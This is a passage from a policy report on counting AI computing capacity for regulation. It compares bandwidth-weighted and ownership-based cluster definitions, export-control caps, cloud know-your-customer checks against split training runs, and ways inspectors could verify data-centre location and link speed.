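Under the efficiency weight, small differences in L can decide whether an owner is over the threshold. The owner in the example is over it only if L is below 1.19. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the loss with eight replicas was about 1.25-fold for a model with 2.4 billion parameters, which would put the owner just under the threshold, at 0.95 × 10^20. The loss shrank as models grew, so it may well be below 1.19 for the much larger models that these sites would train, but nobody has published a test. With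 four replicas and 10 billion parameters, the measured loss was only about 6%, which would put an owner with four sites over the threshold. The extrapolated loss of 31% used in the table would put the same owner under it.

### Which total is closer to the truth?

The efficiency total of 0.79 × 10^20 is probably too high for links this slow. L measures how much less the replicas learn from the same computation, but leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data. In the experiments behind the 1.5-fold figure, the replicas merged every 30 steps. Eight sites of this size would each need about 34 Gbit/s to merge that often with 4-bit values. With 1 Gbit/s, they would have to merge much less often or compress their updates much further, and the loss would be somewhat larger. A more careful efficiency weight would divide the total by L and multiply it by the share of time the chips are busy, so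 calculating it would require the link speed.

The link-speed total of 0.16 × 10^20 is probably too low, because it wrongly assumes that a site with a hundredth of the reference speed contributes only a hundredth of its computing power. Suppose B₀ is 10 Gbit/s, the speed these sites need to merge 4-bit values every 100 steps. The formula then gives 0.25 × 10^20. If the developer kept to that method on 1 Gbit/s links, the whole run would slow to about a tenth of its normal speed, or 0.12 × 10^20, about half the formula's total. The developer would then do better to use the largest site alone. If the developer merged less often, the eight sites could achieve much more than the formula's total.

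So the sites' real capability for training one large model is between 0.15 × 10^20, which a single site can reach without any links, and roughly 0.8 × 10^20. Most of the uncertainty comes from training methods rather than hardware.

### Gradual discounts and harmless chips

The main attraction of weighting is that a small change in link speed changes the count only slightly. Under a plain test of 100 Gbit/s with no location condition, the eight sites would count as eight clusters of 0.15 × 10^20 each if their links ran at 99 Gbit/s, but as one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 at 101 Gbit/s. Under the link-speed weight, the total would be 1.18 × 10^20 at 99 Gbit/s and 1.19 × 10^20 at 101 Gbit/s.

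Weighting doesn't remove the cliff entirely, because the rule still compares the total with a threshold. The eight sites would pass 10^20 once their links reached about 82 Gbit/s, so an owner with 100 Gbit/s links could still escape the rule by slowing them by a fifth. But the critical speed would fall as the owner's computing power grew, to about 34 Gbit/s with twice as many chips at each site. This makes sense, because a larger fleet can lose more of its capacity to slow links and still train a powerful model.

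Weighting would also exclude more collections of chips that can't train anything large. Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. With upload speeds of 0.06 Gbit/s and a B₀ of 100 Gbit/s, the link-speed weight would reduce that to about 1.4 × 10^15, roughly the capacity of one or two H100s.

ChinaTalk makes a broader case against plain totals by comparing two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, connected by fast links in a few purpose-built data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million chips, mostly old or weak, and its 50,000 newest ones are spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana could train the next generation of frontier models.

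The example shows that a total of H100-equivalents can hide a large difference, but network bandwidth accounts for only part of it. ChinaTalk also points to number formats and to memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. A discount for slow links would account for neither. ChinaTalk adds that training may fail altogether if updates arrive late or out of step. Ordinary training carries this risk, but methods designed for slow links avoid it, as the Covenant-72B run showed.

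A weighted count also needs no definition of a "datacenter". Whether two halls count in full depends on whether fast cables connect them, not on whether they share a building or campus.

### Weights go out of date

Any reference speed assumes a training method. Suppose a regulator had set B₀ at 300 Gbit/s, the speed that data parallelism needed for a model with 100 billion parameters in simulations by Douillard and colleagues. Sites with 5 Gbit/s links would still have had a weight of only 1.7% after Streaming DiLoCo made 5 Gbit/s sufficient.

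*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the same objection to proposals to cap the bandwidth between chips. It argues that low-communication training undermines the premise that less bandwidth will greatly delay or degrade a frontier model, and that regulators should use such caps only together with measures that track or limit total computation. The objection applies even more strongly to a weight, which changes only how the regulator counts the chips and, unlike a cap, doesn't restrict what their owner can do.

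Faster chips, by contrast, raise the reference speed. If the owner replaced every H100 with a Rubin chip, which is about four times as fast at 16 bits, the sites would need four times the bandwidth to keep the chips equally busy. Bandwidth doesn't always grow as fast as chip speed. Epoch AI found in a 2024 analysis that H100s lose efficiency at a smaller training scale than the older A100s, because memory and network bandwidth increased less than arithmetic speed between the two chips.

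A regulator could handle faster chips by setting B₀ per unit of computing power instead of as a fixed number of Gbit/s. It couldn't make a similar adjustment for algorithms, because nobody can predict how much the next method will save. L has the same problem, since better methods would reduce the loss from training at separate sites. The efficiency weight would then understate what the sites can do until someone repeated the experiments. Companies that keep their results private might know the correct value years before the regulator does.

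Both weights become less accurate over time, but the link-speed weight can end up much further off. L can't fall much below 1, so an estimate of 1.5 can understate a group of sites by a factor of about 1.5 at most, while a link-speed weight of 1% can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Upgrades after the count

The owner of the eight sites could replace the 1 Gbit/s connections with 100 Gbit/s ones and raise the count from 0.16 to 1.19 × 10^20 without buying any chips. This upgrade may require only new equipment at each end of existing fibre, whereas installing 120,000 more H100-equivalents requires new buildings and a lot of electricity.

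A count weighted by bandwidth is less stable than a count of chips because it changes when the owner upgrades the links between them. Under quarterly reporting, the owner could upgrade the links after one report and finish a 24-day training run of 10^26 operations before the next report was due. Companies routinely expand their networks between reports, so this could happen without any attempt to avoid the rule.

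### Where to measure the speed

The formulas treat B as one number per site, but real networks have many speeds. The first problem is whether to divide a site's bandwidth among its chips. The company with four sites of 30,000 H100-equivalents each has 5 Tbit/s links between them. Measuring bandwidth per site against a B₀ of 100 Gbit/s counts every site in full and gives a total of 1.19 × 10^20. Measuring it per chip gives each chip only 0.17 Gbit/s of a 5 Tbit/s link. Compared with the 800 Gbit/s that a chip typically has inside a modern building, that is a weight of 0.02%, and the total drops to 0.30 × 10^20. The per-site measure gives the better answer here, because 5 Tbit/s is enough for those sites to merge their gradients at every step.

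A per-chip measure makes more sense inside a building, where network designers already use one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), for instance, compares the training performance of clusters with 50 and 100 GB/s per GPU (400 and 800 Gbit/s) at different sizes. A link-speed weight with B₀ at 100 Gbit/s would count clusters at both speeds in full and ignore the difference being studied.

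*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) lists a standard measure that also reflects the shape of the network. This measure, bisection bandwidth, is the smallest total bandwidth between any two equal halves of the cluster. The paper calls this kind of measure the dominant factor in how well distributed training scales.

For the eight sites with 1 Gbit/s links, the result depends on the layout. If the links form a ring, any cut into two connected halves crosses two links, giving 2 Gbit/s. If each site has one 1 Gbit/s line to the internet, four sites can send 4 Gbit/s to the other four. If every site has a separate link to every other, 16 links connect the two halves, giving 16 Gbit/s. A rule based only on link speed would treat all three layouts alike.

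The paper also lists a version that takes the smallest total bandwidth across any cut, even or uneven. This version would work poorly for a regulator, because a single server with a slow connection would determine the figure for the whole network.

Groups of sites cause another difficulty. Suppose the eight sites form two groups of four, with 100 Gbit/s links inside each group and 1 Gbit/s between the groups. If the rule uses each site's fastest link, all eight count in full and the total is 1.19 × 10^20. If it uses the slowest, the total is 0.16 × 10^20. The sensible answer is 0.60 × 10^20, which counts one group in full and the other at 1%. To get it, the regulator must decide which sites form a group before applying the weights, but the cluster test was supposed to determine that.

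A link's capacity can differ greatly from the traffic on it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers with a 100 Gbit/s connection during several kinds of AI work. Ordinary training of a model with 8 billion parameters averaged about 16 Gbit/s. When they used DiLoCo and merged every 500 steps, the total data fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, sent in occasional bursts of up to 1.6 Gbit/s.

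With B₀ at 100 Gbit/s, the second server's weight would be 100% based on link capacity, 16% based on traffic during ordinary training and at most 1.6% based on traffic during DiLoCo, although the equipment was the same in each case. Weighting by traffic would reward a developer for adopting a more efficient method, so a weight should use capacity, even though capacity overstates how much data the sites exchange.

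The Bureau of Industry and Security met some of these difficulties before 2006, when it rejected formulas that included interconnect bandwidth because they raised problems of definition and required confidential data. The problems of definition remain, but the need for confidential data is now a weaker objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already record chip types, network layout and bandwidth use for billing and for running their services. However, each company's records cover only that company, and chips that owners run for themselves are left out.

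### Work that needs little bandwidth

Both weights measure how well separate sites can pretrain one large model. Running finished models requires far less communication between racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters:

- In training, each copy of the model sends and receives about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step. With 10-second steps, that is on the order of 10^11 bytes per second.
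- In serving customers, a GPU produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes each. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second.

At that rate, a site with 15,000 GPUs would need only about 2.4 Gbit/s to serve all its customers. If B₀ is 100 Gbit/s, a link of that speed gives the site a weight of 2.4%, even though its chips could work at full speed. For a rule about how much AI a company or country can run, the weighted count would be too low by a factor of about 40.

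The links inside a small group of chips still matter for running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers typically spread training across thousands of chips, so limiting the links between groups of about a hundred could obstruct training while leaving room to run large models. With groups of only four chips and slow links between them, a data centre couldn't run large models efficiently either. A weight meant for running models would therefore depend on the size of these groups and hardly at all on the connection between sites.

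Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines both kinds of work. One of the eight sites could update the model while the other seven generated attempts, and 1 Gbit/s links are fast enough to do this with a 32-billion-parameter model. All eight sites would then contribute to one model, but weighting by link speed would count seven of them at 1%.

The error is smaller for the largest models. Sending two trillion parameters at 16 bits each over a 1 Gbit/s link would take almost nine hours, so the sites would work with old versions of the model most of the time. At 100 Gbit/s, it would take about five minutes.

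Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that bandwidth limits in general are weak against reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters and so produces less traffic. They leave open how much a developer could achieve with either under a limit.

### Floors, revisions and links that can be upgraded

A regulator could reduce the largest errors by setting a floor below which no site's weight could fall. With a floor of 10%, the eight sites would count as 0.25 × 10^20 instead of 0.16 × 10^20. With a floor of 50%, they would count as 0.67 × 10^20. The definition would cover them only if the floor were at least 82%, and the count would then be close to an unweighted sum.

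A low floor does help with very large fleets. If an owner spread chips thinly over many sites with 1 Gbit/s links, the owner would need about 10 million H100-equivalents to reach 10^20 with a weight of 1%, but only about a million with a floor of 10%. With that floor, Folding@home would still have counted as just 2.4 × 10^17. A floor therefore limits how wrong the count can be if training methods improve, while keeping most of the protection for harmless chips.

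Regular revision would keep the weights closer to current methods. Under the SCALE Act, officials would reset the export limits every year, but could not change the underlying measures until 24 months after the first assessment. They would have to give Congress 90 days' notice of any change, and either of two committees could block it. This schedule would be too slow for B₀, since Google researchers published major new versions of DiLoCo in 2025 and 2026.

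Updating by an automatic formula could be faster. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act allows officials to update its training threshold but sets no formula for doing so. For a bandwidth weight, the law could tie B₀ to the lowest speed at which a published method has trained a large model with less than, say, 5% extra computation. This formula would still miss methods that companies keep secret, and officials would have to judge whether a result from a small model applies to a large one.

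To account for upgrades, the regulator could count the speed a site could reach within a fixed period, perhaps six months, instead of its speed on the reporting date. That would include any upgrades on order. But most data centres could obtain a 100 Gbit/s connection in six months, so with B₀ at 100 Gbit/s, nearly every large site would count in full and the weight would discount only small or remote ones.

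The discount would be more reliable if the owner couldn't raise the speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to build such a limit into chips. The first groups chips into a fixed pod, with fast links inside and very limited communication with chips outside it. The second puts an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. A regulator could reserve the discount for chips with one of these limits and count all others in full.

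The limit would have to be very low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that limits should make large training runs take about 100 times longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran tests on two servers and propose a limit of about 0.001 to 0.01 Gbit/s between servers. The 1 Gbit/s links in the example are at least 100 times faster, which also suggests that a weight of 1% is too small for them. Locks also aren't ready for general use, since Ansari ranks hardware enforcement among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need.

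### Estimating capability and accounting for chips

Weighting works best for estimating who can train the largest models. If two companies have equal numbers of chips, but one has a single campus and the other has eight sites with slow links, a weighted estimate can show that difference. An analyst can also update the estimate when a new method appears without changing anyone's legal duties. The estimate can be a range, and for the eight sites, "0.15 to 0.8 × 10^20" shows the uncertainty better than either weighted total alone.

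The efficiency weight is the better starting point for such an estimate, if the analyst also allows for time lost waiting for data. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* criticises FLOP/s and bandwidth figures because they measure theoretical ceilings, not actual performance. The link-speed weight multiplies one ceiling by another, so it doesn't measure actual performance either. A company that has trained a model across its sites could instead report the rate it achieved. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* similarly defines a cluster's performance as its total throughput in large-scale pretraining with all available GPUs.

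Weighting is a poor basis for deciding who has to report. Owners would need the current value of B₀ or L to know whether the rule applied to them, and a research paper that revised either value could move them in or out of coverage. An unweighted total for each owner avoids this. The regulator could collect each owner's chip count and link speeds, then calculate any weighted estimate itself.

Bandwidth weighting is even less suitable for a treaty that tries to account for every chip. Scher and colleagues measure capacity in H100-equivalents with no discount for slow links, and don't rely on a distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips. Inspectors need to notice when hardware goes missing, however it was connected. If chips at a poorly connected site had a weight of 1%, removing 100,000 H100s from it would lower a country's total by only 1,000. Whoever took them could put them in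 one building with fast links, where they would count in full.

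## Would counting by owner or by joint use close the gap?

A rule can ignore distance and link speed and count either all the chips a company owns or controls, wherever they are, or all the chips that work on the same training run, whoever owns them. US export officials wrote the ownership method into law in January 2025 but never enforced it.

### How the AI Diffusion rule added up chips

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and caps that depended on the buyer and the destination. It measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), the score from the 2023 export rule, which gives an H100 about 15,832 points. The calculation did not include the network links between chips, so a thousand H100s had the same TPP whether they were in one hall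 or spread across ten cities.

The United States and 18 allies faced few restrictions, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off. The table lists the main caps for the countries in between.

| What the cap applied to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country's other licensed imports, in total to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
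| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company and country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits, so a whole country's quota was about half the threshold for one reportable cluster.

Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a status that replaced these caps with limits set as shares of their total chips, including those owned by subsidiaries and parents. A US company with a million H100s could have kept at most 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 outside the allied countries and at most 70,000 in any one of those other countries. A fixed cap gives a company a reason to hide chips, but a limit set as a share removes that reason for chips at home, because a larger total lets the company place more abroad.

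The rule still drew a boundary by location, because an approved company's cap applied separately in each country. BIS based the caps on the size of cluster needed to train the largest models, and set them about a year behind the frontier. It therefore treated all of a company's chips in one country as a possible cluster, but not its chips across neighbouring countries. A company approved in four countries could have had 1.28 million H100s by 2027 and linked them by fibre.

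The exception for small orders was easier to exploit. It applied to each "ultimate consignee", meaning the entity that owned the chips, and BIS's explanation didn't tell buyers to count their affiliates' purchases. Sixty shell companies could have bought enough H100s in one year to reach 10^20 operations per second, and twenty could have done it in three years. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, expected this, since Huawei had already used a network of shell companies to buy other restricted technology. The purchases would have left records, because each buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, but officials would have had to work out which buyers were affiliated.

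### Rescission and the November 2026 rule

BIS announced in May 2025, the month when companies would have had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how well the count worked. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary of the replacement rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

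One ownership test remained in force throughout. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country, even if the company is elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. Tracing chips to the ultimate parent can be surprising. Patel and colleagues point out that Volvo would count as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

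The November 2026 rule counts by user instead of owner. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the export controls by using chips remotely in third countries. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to customers with a parent company in an embargoed country. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities connected closely enough to work as one, for example by pooling their hardware, spreading jobs among sites and copying data between them. The definition doesn't specify a distance or network speed.

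This definition works better for a cloud company that runs its sites as one system than for a customer who combines separate sites. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres and trains one model on all 7,000 with low-communication methods. Each site is below the limit, and the sites would probably not count as linked because the definition covers how the facilities operate, not what a customer runs on them. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key topics for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

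### Counting the chips in one training run

A joint-use definition would cover the developer with ten data centres, because it counts all the chips that work on the same run. MIRI's draft treaty includes a condition of this kind.

Such a definition measures how much hardware works on a model at once, whereas a threshold on the run's total FLOP measures how much work goes into the model. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would take 292 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The run would reach the order's threshold for models, but the chips would have only a tenth of the capacity in its threshold for clusters. Conversely, 120,000 H100s working together for one week would exceed the cluster threshold but complete only about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. A regulator needs the total to identify powerful models and the joint-use count to identify which machines to inspect or shut down.

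The drafter also has to decide which machines belong to a training run. In the reinforcement learning run INTELLECT-2, a definition limited to machines that exchange gradients would have left out the four-fifths of the computing power that only generated text. A broader definition could include every machine whose output is used to train the same model, but it might also cover a company that sold the developer synthetic data months earlier.

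The main weakness of a joint-use definition is that a cluster exists only during a joint run. The regulator can't register a company's four linked sites as one cluster in advance, although the company could combine them in a day. For rented chips, the cloud provider usually has some warning. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that customers have to request thousands of scarce GPUs in advance, normally through a sales team. When a company uses its own chips, no such record exists outside the company.

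### Runs divided among cloud providers

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers identify their largest customers, much as banks do. A provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. The checks would be required once a customer's total operations reached a threshold. The provider can calculate that total from the chip-hours on the customer's bill, without seeing any code or data. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to complete the checks, and it would cut off a customer who reached the threshold without passing them.

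Chip-hours are only a rough guide to the size of a training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the final training run, so a customer may reach the threshold with a much smaller model than the rule is meant to cover.

Counting at each provider separately also lets developers avoid the threshold by splitting a run. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations evenly among three providers, each sees 33% of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the first warning. Banks have the same problem with customers who split deposits to avoid the reports required above $10,000, a practice called structuring. Structuring is a crime in the US, but banks and officials still have to detect it.

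To detect structuring, Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about their customers. US antitrust law may restrict this because the providers compete with each other. Antitrust authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim recommend similar guidance for AI computing. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers identify their shared customers without revealing the others.

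Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, give a more detailed procedure:

1. Each provider labels a job as training if the customer declares it as such, or if its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers all exceed set limits. A job that exceeds only one or two of these is "potentially training".
2. Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, under an identifier for each customer.
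3. The body adds up a customer's jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined operations or speed exceed a threshold, someone inspects the customer.

This would catch the developer with three providers, if all three recognise it as the same customer. It would also flag some companies that train nothing. A chatbot company that rents 10,000 H100s on a fast network could pass 10^26 theoretical operations in 117 days just by serving its users. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies operate at that scale and a missed training run could do much more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

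Seferis and Fist's assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is less convincing. They mean providers that can each support a frontier run, but a developer who divides a run can use smaller ones. They themselves say that detection would be harder if a run could be split into a hundred small jobs instead of ten large ones.

They also doubted that low-communication training would work at scale, citing experiments with up to a billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument, but their point about traffic still partly holds. At about 2 GB per update, each participant in that run would have downloaded roughly 2.5 terabytes a day from the others. That would stand out if a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside. However, Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could hide the regular pattern by delaying some exchanges. The procedure fails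 if the parts of a model need to exchange almost no data, for example if a developer trains separate expert networks and combines them at the end.

Little of this is in place. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer identification and monitoring was moving too slowly given the risk. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only in cooperative settings. Ansari also reports that accuracy drops when a training run is spread across providers.

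### Three test cases

The following cases each involve 120,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second. The threshold is 10^20.

- A company owns four sites with 30,000 each, linked by 5 Tbit/s fibre.
- A cloud provider owns all the chips and rents 400 each to 300 unrelated customers.
- Four independent firms with 30,000 each link their sites to train one model.

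| Case | Largest total by owner (× 10^20) | Covered? | Largest total by joint use (× 10^20) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, four sites | 1.19 | Yes | 1.19 during a joint run, otherwise 0.30 or less | Only during the run |
| Cloud provider | 1.19 | Yes | 0.004 | No |
| Four firms pooling chips | 0.30 | No | 1.19 | Yes |

For the company with four sites, counting by owner gives the right answer and takes little work. The company already has an inventory of its chips, and the total changes only when it buys, sells or retires some. Under a joint-use count, the company would have to track which job each site was working on and report whenever a large enough combination of sites started on the same job.

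Counting by owner also covers the **cloud provider**, although no customer can train anything large with 400 chips. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the rule's purpose. The provider could give all 120,000 chips to one customer when the current contracts end, so a regulator has some reason to know about them. If the rule only requires a report, the provider just has to compile one inventory. If it requires safety measures for large training runs, the provider would have to pay for measures that none of its customers need.

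Counting by joint use gives the right answer for the provider, but it costs more because the provider has to check its customers and monitor what they do. Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on comparable duties in 2022. Checks for AI computing should cost far less, since Egan and Heim would apply full checks only to the few customers near the frontier. Patel and colleagues object that the Diffusion rule would have made confidential computing, which prevents the provider from seeing a customer's data, "effectively illegal", because providers would have had to know what customers with ten thousand or more GPUs were training. Checking chip-hours and network layout instead avoids much of this intrusion, but it doesn't prove what a job is for, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify.

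Counting by owner fails most clearly with the four firms. Each has less than a third of the threshold, and none controls the others. If they put the chips into a joint company, that company would be covered, so they would have a reason to keep the arrangement informal. Counting by joint use covers them, but someone has to know the total. Each firm can easily report its own 30,000 chips but depends on its partners for the rest.

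Kryś and colleagues call training across sites "distributed" if a central entity coordinates it and "decentralised" if contributors supply the chips without a coordinator. The law can require the coordinator of a distributed run to report it. But in a fully decentralised run, machines could join without anyone's approval and organise the work among themselves, so there would be no obvious company to hold responsible for reporting. Kryś and colleagues found no project that was fully decentralised in this way by 2025, though some were aiming for it.

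### A low line for owners and a higher one for linked chips

Since the two counts fail in different cases, a regulator could use both. For example, it could require every owner to register once its chips, including those of its affiliates, reach 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,100 H100s. Each owner would report the location of each site, the number of chips there and the capacity of its links to other sites, including sites that belong to other owners. Stricter duties, such as reporting planned training runs, would apply to any linked group of chips above 10^20 operations per second.

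Registration would affect few companies. Owners other than the five largest had a combined 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Divided evenly, that would have been enough for at most about 455 companies to have 10,100 each, and the true number would be much lower.

This arrangement helps because the regulator's knowledge of the chips no longer depends on the speed at which sites count as linked, which is the hardest number to set. If a new training method worked over slower links, officials could lower that speed and apply it to the sites already on the register.

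The company with four sites would register and have the stricter duties. The four firms pooling their chips would too, because each has about three times the registration minimum and would have to report the fibre linking it to the others. The cloud provider would register, but it would also pass the higher threshold if its sites were linked. To avoid this, the rule could count rented chips by customer when applying the higher threshold, and require the provider to give notice before any customer and its affiliates together passed 10^20.

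An owner register would still miss a developer that owns no chips and rents 30,000 H100s from each of four clouds. Providers would have to report every customer above 10^19 under a common identifier, so that the regulator could add up the four contracts. Egan and Heim propose a similar structure, with basic identity checks for all cloud customers and full checks at the frontier threshold.

Firms could still split capacity to stay below the lower minimum. Twelve firms with 10,000 H100s each would have the same combined capacity as the four, and none would have to register. With a minimum of 10^18, or about 1,010 H100s, splitting the same capacity would take about 120 firms, but up to 4,550 owners outside the largest five might have to register. A duty on whoever coordinates a joint run would cover the twelve firms with less burden on everyone else, but it would depend on the coordinator's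 honesty.

A national rule also applies only to owners and providers within its jurisdiction. A developer could rent half its chips from an American cloud and half from one in a country with no such register, and the American regulator would see only half the run. Egan and Heim warn that strict rules in one country could push customers towards providers elsewhere. They recommend an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them.

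## Could inspectors check location and link speed?

All the definitions so far rely on owners to report their chips, sites and links. To check those reports, a regulator needs its own evidence of where the chips are and how much data the links can carry. Location is easier to check at large sites because they need a lot of power and cooling, but link speed leaves few outward signs.

### Finding undeclared sites

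Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, think that sites of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches similar conclusions by working out what a site of each size looks like from outside.

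| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | MIRI's estimate | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Hard to hide | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Can probably be located | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Unclear | Much harder |
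| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | Difficult | No distinctive sign |

Cooling is the main clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In the study behind the 10 MW limit, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out that someone could hide a site of 10,000 chips or more.

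The 10 MW limit corresponds to more computing power as chips improve. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips, a 10 MW site has the capacity of about 16,000 H100s, which is still far below the 2023 order's threshold. It is also about half the size of each of the four linked sites in the earlier example, so satellites should be able to find all four.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about detecting small sites. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average American households. Most businesses use much less at night. In one measured sample, only 0.8% of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro in Canada looked for cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts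 each, by comparing the power leaving its substations with the power its meters recorded. It cut electricity theft by more than 80%.

Grid data can't single out a small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business, so inspectors would have to visit sites. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use enough power to contain 16 chips without standing out. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations within two years would need about 130 such clusters. Around 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Less favourable assumptions raise the figure to about 6,700. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

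Smaller runs are harder to catch because there are fewer clusters to find. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 13 clusters, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections a year. Parshall's table stops there, but MIRI's treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations, and two clusters could complete a run of that size in the same period. By the same method, finding one of the two would take about 91,000 inspections a year, even if inspectors never missed a cluster at a site they visited.

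These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Parshall assumes the regulator can trust the grid data and enter buildings, which suits a government enforcing its own law. MIRI also has to consider governments that hide chips from each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts and considers that too little to reveal a site that a state is trying to hide. It recommends tracking chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so supplier records can also help. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips have no traceable owner, which sets a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

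### Confirming where declared chips are

A site visit gives the most direct evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure in which the owner first provides an inventory, a rack map and shipping records. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and confirm that the equipment works. This shows which chips are in the building that day, provided the inspectors have a reliable record of which chips should be there. A live video tour directed by an auditor costs less but gives weaker evidence.

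The regulator can also ask owners to send it chips. Under one proposal, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Prompt delivery is good evidence that the chip was already in the country. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults.

A third method uses the chip itself. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

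maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 millisecond places a chip within 100 km of the landmark. Two chips that both reply in 1 millisecond could be in the same rack or 200 km apart. WhiteFiber's two data centres, 83 km apart, could both pass such a test from one landmark. Placing a chip within 100 metres would require the whole exchange, including the time the chip needs to sign its reply, to take no more than a microsecond.

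Delays in real networks loosen the bound. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research that found an extra delay of about 5 milliseconds at the edge of the network. Adding 5 milliseconds to a round trip widens the bound by 500 km. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area again, because the chip must be within range of all of them. A slow reply means that the chip could be far away, but doesn't prove that it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could then assume the worst.

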